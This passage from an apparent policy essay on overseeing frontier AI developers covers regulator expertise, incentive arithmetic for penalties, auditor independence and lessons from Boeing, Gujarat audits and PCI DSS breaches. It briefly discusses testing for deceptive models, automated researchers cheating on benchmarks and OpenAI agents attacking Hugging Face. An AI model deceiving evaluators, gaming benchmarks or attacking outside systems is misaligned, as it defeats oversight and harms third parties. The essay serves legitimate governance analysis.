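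The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' quality scores with how often the papers were cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they reported no correlation for accepted papers, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

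Unlike the NeurIPS committees, a safety regulator doesn't have to fill a fixed number of places, could spend weeks on one developer, and would care less about novelty. These differences should make its decisions more consistent, but it would also have to predict whether a method will work on systems that don't exist yet, which the committees didn't have to do. If the NeurIPS results carry over at all, they suggest that experts could reject clearly bad safety research but would struggle to say which of two respectable programmes deserved a penalty.

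### Agreement on practices

Experts agree much more about what developers should do than about whose research is best. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 51 of the 92 people contacted replied. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices. About 98% agreed that developers of highly capable AI should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

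The survey may overstate the consensus because Schuett and colleagues chose whom to ask, almost half didn't reply, and agreeing with a good practice in a survey doesn't commit anyone to following it. The statements were also general, such as that developers should use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques. Leike and Bowkis could both endorse that while disagreeing about which techniques qualify. Researchers can therefore broadly agree on practices while disagreeing deeply about research.

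A regulator could still require developers to carry out the practices that almost everyone supports, and to keep records that researchers of any persuasion would need. Chen and colleagues' paper is a reasonable model for those records. It reports how many methods the automated researchers tried, which benchmarks they optimized for, which they never saw, and how often they cheated. Leike could use that information to argue that the methods work, and a sceptic could use it to look for overfitting, so requiring it wouldn't commit the regulator to either view.

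It would be riskier to require a particular research programme, or to tie penalties to a score that only one group of researchers considers meaningful. The regulator could be wrong, and developers would have a reason to move people away from approaches that later turned out to be better.

### Testing for deception and preventing it

A mandatory test for deception in a highly capable model would require evaluators to outwit a system that may be trying to avoid detection. Preventing deception might be easier, because a good training process would never produce a deceptive model. If so, the most valuable safety work might be research on training, which a test of the finished model would measure poorly.

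Suppose that 10 out of every 100 models trained in the usual way are deceptive, and that an official test catches half of them and never fails an honest model. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 are deceptive, or about 5.3%. A new training method that reduced the number of deceptive models to 2 in 100 would be safer, even without a test, than the usual method with the test. But if developers get legal credit only for passing the test, they would gain hardly any by adopting the new method, since 95% of their models already pass. Once everyone treats passing as proof of safety, a developer will find it hard to justify spending more on prevention.

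Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting evidence about how a developer trained a model as well as how the model behaved. Somebody would still have to show that the training method prevents deception, which requires a way to detect deception. Researchers can partly get around this with "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned for study. They know which of these models are deceptive, so they can check whether a method works. But a method that works on a planted fault may fail on one that arises naturally, and an official would need considerable expertise to judge whether it will. A fixed behavioural test is much easier to administer, so a regulator may well choose it even if research on training would do more to prevent deception.

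## The expertise regulators need to judge a developer's safety work

Researchers who disagree about which alignment work matters most can still recognize work that is plainly bad. A regulator can use that ability only if it employs such researchers, shows them the evidence and can act on what they find. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that even a disclosure rule depends on agencies with the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information. Britain and the US federal government employ skilled testers, but these testers cannot penalize developers. Some American states can fine developers but have little visible testing capacity.

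### What a substantive review takes

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. In a substantive review, an official has to judge whether the work behind that claim is sound and sufficient, which requires knowing whether the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed. A model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software and tools wrapped around it. The Washington think tank IFP points out that evaluators must experiment to find the most effective set-up. They must also read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

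Checking only the final result can miss serious failures. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process.

Reviewers also need computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A reviewer with less computing power than a determined attacker may therefore confirm a reassuring but wrong result. IFP's proposed $84 million budget for an American testing centre includes only about $6 million for computing, which may be too little if AISI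 is right.

Even with access to a developer's model, regulators still need access to its records. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report depended on Anthropic choosing to answer METR's questions. An agency that relies on voluntary cooperation will learn more from developers whose safety work is sound than from those it should worry about.

All this takes time, and a developer about to launch has little to spare. Ready-made tests help, and IFP expects many of them to run for years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic, since METR could no longer robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol with its tasks.

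### Bodies that test and bodies that penalize

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about $80 million a year, going by the Associated Press's comparison of AISI with its American counterpart. It has no regulatory powers, and developers let it test their models voluntarily.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a temporary loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists CAISI's agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, but no law obliges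 these companies to act on the results.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The department's technical experts at CAISI seem to have tested the technology days before the restrictions began, but Transformer reports that their evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose them.

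The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to combining technical expertise with enforcement power, since it can evaluate models and the Commission can fine developers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a parliamentary reply that puts its staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. By August 2026, Forkast put the total at about 165. But the office has many other jobs, including promoting AI innovation. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

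California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries, mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its counterpart in New York is the financial regulator's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT has opened a portal for filings, and the National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. Neither state appears to have published how many technical specialists will read the summaries. Lawyers would need experts to show that an evaluation lacked substance, though they can prove without much help that a document is missing.

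| Body | Staff | Access to models and records | Power to penalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | About 165, including over 40 in AI safety | Can demand both | Commission can fine |
| **UK AISI** | Over 100 technical staff | By agreement | None |
| **US CAISI** | Less than a third of AISI's total | By agreement | None |
| **California Office of Emergency Services** | No AI figure found | Receives developers' filings | None; Attorney General sues |
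| **New York DIGIT** | No figure found | Receives filings; can add reporting rules | $1,000 a day for faulty disclosure statements; Attorney General sues for the rest |

### Competing with developers for staff

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in 2027. The request would create 34 posts, most with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. AISI pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension.

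Developers pay far more than regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Even the temporary human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study earned $150 an hour, or $300,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Developers also employ far more people. OpenAI alone has thousands of staff, although most don't work on safety.

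Salaries and benefits would take only about a third of CAISI's proposed $16 million funding increase, and much of the rest would go to equipment, contracts and other running costs. NIST predicts that the extra money would let CAISI publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. But Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and Senator Budd's office (2026) raised similar reports in a letter to two White House officials. More evaluators won't help outsiders check developers' claims if they can't publish what they find.

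Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills for it in November. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a limited centre running basic evaluations, and that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it.

### When sound work pays

A developer compares the cost of doing safety work properly with the risk of punishment for doing it badly. Suppose sound work costs $S$ more than hollow work, and the penalty is $P$. Reviewers punish hollow work with probability $d$, but they sometimes make mistakes and punish sound work with probability $f$. Sound work then costs the developer an extra $S + fP$ on average, and hollow work costs it $dP$. Sound work is cheaper only if

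$$(d - f)P > S$$

If $S$ is $40 million, a $1 million penalty is not enough even with perfect reviewers. A $1.5 billion penalty (3% of a $50 billion turnover) is enough if $d - f$ exceeds about 2.7 percentage points.

A developer is punished only if the regulator examines its safety work, the reviewers condemn that work, and a court upholds the penalty. Suppose that courts uphold half of all penalties, whether or not the developer deserved them.

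| Quality of review | Share of work examined | Hollow work condemned | Sound work condemned | $d - f$ | Financial incentive for sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled reviewers** | 25% | 40% | 10% | 3.75 points | $56 million |
| **Half as many reviews** | 12.5% | 40% | 10% | 1.9 points | $28 million |
| **Less skilled reviewers** | 25% | 40% | 25% | 1.9 points | $28 million |
| **Guesswork on every case** | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0 points | nothing |

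Only skilled reviewers with enough staff give the developer the incentive it needs to do sound work, which must exceed $40 million. Hiring more reviewers who can only guess at the work's quality doesn't help, because a developer gains nothing from sound work that reviewers can't recognize.

A larger fine can make up for weak reviewers, but honest developers then pay for the reviewers' mistakes. With the less skilled reviewers in the table, a developer doing sound work would pay an average of $47 million in undeserved penalties, more than the $40 million the work itself costs.

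A regulator can reduce this harm by punishing only clear failures. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that experts can identify these fairly well. If the skilled reviewers condemned just 25% of hollow work and 1% of sound work, the incentive would still be $45 million, but the average undeserved penalty would fall from $19 million to about $2 million.

These numbers are invented. The Commission might impose much less than its maximum fine, though bad publicity could add to the penalty. But the calculation shows why testing alone deters so little. However accurate CAISI's tests are, if nobody can impose a penalty based on its findings, $P$ is zero apart from the damage to a developer's reputation, and CAISI can't cause that damage while its reports stay secret.

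### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator short of experts can ask the company it regulates to supply them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees make some technical findings on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that made these findings, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The arrangement made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA.

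The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA had delegated much of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing, and some of the officials who needed to understand the change did not learn of it. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

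A congressional investigation later found that Boeing knew a test pilot in its simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency. Representatives also had their employer's interests to consider, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

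Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. More expertise at the FAA might have prevented the first crash, but the second is harder to explain by a lack of expertise. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

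Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the head of the FAA told senators that his agency had been too hands-off and too focused on auditing paperwork.

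American AI laws delegate more than the FAA did. The FAA had its own safety standards and could take work back from Boeing, whereas California lets a developer write the standard and assess its own work against it. Late changes are also a danger with AI. A developer might give a model new tools or more computing power after testing it, and a reviewer who had approved the original version would need to know about the change.

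### Better pay, borrowed staff and AI reviewers

Governments could pay technical staff more than other officials. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000, at the top of the normal federal scale, and a total cost of about $350,000 per person including benefits and overheads. At that rate, 100 specialists would cost $35 million a year. Salaries probably don't have to match OpenAI's, since AISI has built a large technical team without doing so. Money also isn't the only obstacle. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had attracted researchers from Google and AISI but still had no lead scientific adviser and no head of its safety unit.

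Agencies can also use short appointments. Kratsios wants talented people to serve "tours of duty", and agencies can borrow staff from one another. IFP considers borrowing a stopgap that would not be enough even for a limited CAISI. Staff who leave after two years also take their knowledge of developers' systems with them, and they often go to work for the developers.

This movement can make a regulator too friendly to the industry, a problem known as regulatory capture. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work there. Recruiting only people without such ties would be hard, because developers employ so many of the people who know how frontier models work.

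Research on other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. An AI evaluator could similarly impress employers by publishing a serious flaw, but one who privately decides that a safety plan is adequate is in a position more like a patent examiner's. Publishing reviews, and making staff wait before joining a company they reviewed, should therefore reduce the risk of leniency, although a long wait would put off some applicants.

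Politicians can capture an agency too. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

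AI could help a small agency examine more work, because a model can search thousands of test records for signs of cheating much faster than a person can. But the best models come from the companies under review, and several copies of one model may miss the same mistake. An AI reviewer's verdict can also depend on small choices, such as the grading scale, which made a large difference in Heidari and colleagues' study. A regulator could sensibly use AI to decide which records its staff should read, but a penalty should rest on evidence that a person has checked.

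### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that could enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that piecemeal rules depend on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the United States doesn't have. They also doubt that the industry could police itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, but some critics still consider it weak.

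Congress has considered smaller steps. One bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. A broader draft bill would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors.

A new agency could build on the skill government testers have already shown. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. They list none from CAISI, but Transformer says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

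A vulnerability is easier to verify than the quality of a research programme. If AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can repeat the attack and see that it works. An agency could therefore begin by penalizing failures of this kind, since reviewers would rarely punish sound work by mistake. It could leave aside disputes about the best approach to alignment.

Developers may tell testers less if the testers can punish them. Companies currently show AISI unreleased models knowing that it can't fine them. Aviation deals with a similar problem by separating the investigators who explain crashes from the FAA, which enforces the rules. An AI agency could similarly separate its testing and enforcement staff, but it would still need a legal right to access models and records, because developers could otherwise withhold whatever might lead to a fine.

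## Outside auditors and what they are asked to check

A state that can't hire enough specialists can order developers to pay for their own inspection. Illinois is the first state to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and six companies have told the White House that they will use outside auditors voluntarily.

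The new schemes mostly provide for conformity audits, which establish whether a firm did what its own documents say. Establishing whether that was enough takes a substantive review.

### How poor safety work can pass an audit

In Illinois, a safety framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose a developer writes this clause:

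> Before releasing a frontier model, our safety committee will review the test results and decide whether our mitigations are adequate.

The auditor asks for the committee's minutes. The committee met nine days before the release, read a 12-page summary of the tests and voted that the mitigations were adequate. The auditor confirms that the summary matches the test records and that the committee had the power to delay the release. The developer passes the audit because it kept its promise.

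But the tests were poor. The developer's engineers put 200 dangerous requests to the model, once each, in English, and it refused 197. They never reworded a refused request or translated it, as a determined attacker would. The clause didn't specify how hard the engineers had to try, so the auditor has no deviation to report.

| A conformity auditor asks | A substantive reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Did the committee meet before the release? | Could its members judge the results? |
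| Did it see the test results? | Did the testers try hard enough to defeat the safeguards? |
| Did it record a decision? | Does the evidence support that decision? |

A strict auditor might object that nobody can review adequacy with so little evidence. But a developer that picks its own auditor can choose one who reads the clause more loosely.

If a developer made a more specific promise, such as having an outside laboratory attack its model for two weeks, the auditor could check the contract and the dates. But audits, like fines for breaking a framework, hold developers to their promises and so give them another reason to promise little.

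### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Access | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Compliance with the framework and disclosure duties; internal controls | Developer; the state and the public get a redacted report |
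| **California SB 813** | Whoever wants an assessment | Assessed firm may pay | By agreement | Risks of an AI system or model | No duty to publish |
| **California AB 1405** | Usually the audited firm | Usually the audited firm | By agreement; auditor must disclose gaps | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Audited firm |
| **White House Accord** | Company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Committee of the company's board |

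Illinois has the only compulsory audit scheme. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on the developer's premises.

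The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, and could therefore criticize a safety committee that had no power to stop a release.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closer to the substance of safety work than the other audited duties do. If the developer in the example had publicly called its safeguards robust against determined attackers, the auditor would have to ask what supported the claim, though the developer could still rely on the good-faith exception.

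The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The Act gives them no express right to the full report, although the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. The Act sets a penalty for a developer that skips the audit, but none for an auditor who wrongly passes a developer.

### What California removed before passing its laws

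Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The first, SB 813, was originally much stronger. Private bodies would have certified AI models, and a certificate would have protected developers from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The earlier drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first weakened that protection, then removed it along with the certificates.

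They also narrowed the definition of an audit. One version, recorded in an analysis for the California Assembly, included assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft had auditors check whether a model met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements in state law. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. This shifts the auditor's attention from the model to the firm's procedures. The change may have made little practical difference, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that a frontier model must meet.

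SB 813 still allows for some substantive review. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the agency can suspend an organization for misrepresentations or incompetence. But no developer has to hire one. A designated organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly account of its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. A developer that is sued could cite an audit in its defence, but the audit wouldn't settle the case.

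The second law regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without joining a public registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't assess their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited firm in the previous 12 months. They must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would help a reader judge how far to trust a clean report. But the law requires them to give the report only to the audited firm.

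AB 1405 also became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a firm for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

### Voluntary auditors

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

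The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what its monitoring is intended to do, so if it aims to catch only crude misbehaviour and the monitoring does so, an auditor could correctly report success. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards.

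The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A company that neglected its audit would risk embarrassment but no fine. The Accord probably wouldn't excuse the company from the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers comply by following certain federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require equivalent third-party audits.

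Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to go further than periodic audits. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could watch a test as it happens and ask why a team dropped another one, whereas an annual auditor would have to reconstruct all this from whatever records the company had kept.

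Embedding evaluators therefore offers a better chance of substantive review than the other schemes, provided they are allowed to judge the work and not just observe it. But since the pledges are voluntary, the companies will presumably decide who the evaluators are, who pays them, and what they may see and publish, and could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

### The Gujarat experiment

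The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. The control group kept the old system, while the treatment group had a new one:

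- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but according to the back-checks 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

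More honest audits also led plants to pollute less. Plants in the treatment group reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Because most of the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

### Why the choice of auditor matters more than the fee

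An example with invented numbers shows why these reforms could matter for AI. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an adverse report halves its chance of keeping the contract, reporting honestly costs it $2.5 million on average. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this cost, because the developer can pay the full fee and hire another auditor the next year.

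Random assignment removes the auditor's incentive to please the client, because its next job no longer depends on its last report. Back-checks, which repeat part of the audit, make a false report risky. If a false report would earn the auditor $2.5 million and getting caught would cost it $20 million in business from all its clients, lying stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds 12.5%.

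None of the three state laws or the Accord assigns auditors at random, pays them centrally, or pays them for accuracy. These protections are also missing when a company invites in its own evaluators. Illinois could add central payment fairly easily, since it will already charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act and could collect audit fees the same way.

None of the schemes has routine back-checks. AB 1405 comes closest, because it requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years and lets the state investigate complaints about them. An investigator could use those records to repeat the auditor's checks, but only after someone complains, and most outsiders will never see the report. In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone might repeat any of their readings, even if no one was suspicious.

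An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on the company it examines. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. This doesn't show that the findings were biased. But METR might have struggled to do the same work without OpenAI's help, and a fund that paid only auditors' fees wouldn't change that. Under SB 813, California must consider whether an organization is operationally dependent on the company it assesses, and it will have to decide whether free credits count as dependence.

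The Gujarat results apply better to conformity audits than to substantive reviews. A plant's emissions have a true value that a second team can measure and compare with the legal limit. A second auditor could also confirm whether a developer ran a promised test, but two honest reviewers might disagree about whether the test was good enough. If a state paid reviewers to agree with a back-check, they would have a reason to predict the other reviewer's opinion instead of giving their own.

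### Can the audits work in practice?

Few organizations have the staff to judge frontier safety work, and assigning auditors at random would help less with three or four to choose from than with dozens. Illinois partly avoids the shortage by setting a modest standard. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring some consultants. A conformity audit doesn't need many specialists, because an accountant can check contracts, dates and minutes. The delay until 2028 also gives auditors time to recruit. But if accounting firms do most of the audits, they may focus on what accountants know how to check.

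Auditors also have no settled standard to apply. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Supporters can reply that standards often form through practice. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported large stocks of goods that didn't exist. Its auditors had never inspected the stocks because accepted practice didn't require it. The following year the accounting profession made observing a client's inventory a normal part of an audit.

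That example also shows the drawback of learning this way, since the profession changed its practice only after a scandal. Auditors can learn from one another sooner if they can compare their methods. Illinois helps by requiring each report to describe the methodology, but auditors will learn little from one another's reports in California, where the reports are private. Who turns practice into standards also matters. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, whereas under the Accord the companies will write the standards themselves.

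Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, such as the details of a weakness that attackers could exploit. Confidentiality can also help an audit, because it let METR see raw chains of thought that OpenAI was unlikely to publish. But under Illinois's rules, a developer could stop an auditor from copying documents, leaving it with little evidence to defend its conclusions if an official questions the report two years later. Such restrictions could also make it hard to use one audit for both Illinois and California, because California requires supporting evidence to be kept for ten years. A state could solve both problems by requiring the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor read.

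Conformity audits are still worth having, because developers can break even clear promises without anyone outside noticing. If a developer skipped a promised test, an auditor who reviewed the records each year would probably find out. Audits matter most for models a company uses only internally, since customers and independent researchers can't test those.

A conformity audit can also support a substantive review. If a developer promises that a named laboratory will attack its safeguards for two weeks and publish an opinion, an accountant can check that the laboratory had the full two weeks and that the developer didn't alter the laboratory's opinion. The accountant needs no expertise in AI, because the laboratory judges the safety work. But this works only if the developer makes such a promise, which Illinois doesn't require.

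## Checklist compliance and breaches under PCI DSS and SOC 2

Companies that take card payments or store other businesses' data have worked under conformity audits for about twenty years. Attackers probe these companies constantly, so there is far more evidence on how audited firms fare here than in AI. Two schemes are especially common. PCI DSS is a fixed list of security requirements for firms that handle payment cards. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on security measures that a firm largely defines itself, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks.

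### How PCI DSS works

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies run the council that sets the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, as Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'* explains. The standard has twelve main requirements, such as installing firewalls, encrypting card data sent over public networks and testing security regularly. These break down into hundreds of specific checks. Merchants accept the standard in their contracts with the banks that handle their card payments.

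A merchant's size mostly determines who checks its compliance. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs an annual assessment, usually by an outside firm that the PCI Security Standards Council has approved. The merchant hires and pays this assessor. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, and many also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems.

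Card companies fine the banks, which can then recover the money from the firm. *Heartland's Annual Report to SEC Reveals More Investigations*, a 2009 post, quotes the payment processor Heartland on what Visa planned after a breach. Visa would fine Heartland's sponsor banks and put Heartland on probation for two years, and it might disconnect Heartland from its network if Heartland broke the terms. Disconnection could ruin a payment processor, so Visa's threat was much stronger than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

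### Heartland passed with attackers already inside

In December 2007, attackers got into Heartland's network. The Philadelphia Fed's *Heartland Payment Systems* (2010) says they used SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a web form. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, told Digital Transactions that the vulnerable form was on a payroll page for merchants, outside the payment system. Heartland found the injection quickly and thought it had cleaned it up. In early 2008, an outside assessor tried to break into the corporate network and found nothing.

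Heartland received its PCI DSS certificate in April 2008, according to a company statement reproduced in *Statement from Heartland Payment Systems* (Dissent, 2009). Attackers had by then been in its network for about four months. They began taking card data within about two weeks of the assessment, judging by SC Media's *Change of Heart*. Heartland discovered the theft only in January 2009, by which time the attackers had stolen data on about 130 million cards, according to Proskauer's account of the court case in *Data Breach Class Action Fails* (2009).

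PCI DSS requires firms to protect web applications against SQL injection, but it applies only to systems that hold card data or connect to those that do. A payroll page can look unconnected until an attacker finds a route from it to the card data, so even an honest assessment can miss a weakness like this.

Visa and Mastercard said Heartland had fallen out of compliance after the assessment, and temporarily removed it from their lists of compliant providers. Carr concluded that audits "give you a false sense of security". He had an obvious motive to blame the assessors, since his own staff had also failed to remove the attackers. IEEE Spectrum's *Heartland Slowly But Steadily Settles IT Breach Lawsuits*, citing another publication, puts the company's committed payouts at around $140 million, including $41.4 million to Mastercard.

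Shareholders also sued Heartland after the theft of 130 million card numbers, arguing that it had misled them by saying it placed significant emphasis on security. A federal court dismissed the case. Hunton's *Class Action Lawsuit Against Heartland Dismissed* reports that the court found it equally plausible that Heartland had emphasized security but attackers had overcome its defences anyway. The theft therefore didn't establish how careful the company had been.

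### Target had the alerts

Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed its PCI DSS assessment on 20 September 2013, and attackers entered its network 53 days later. Its finance chief gave senators the assessment date and named Trustwave as the assessor in written answers, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014).

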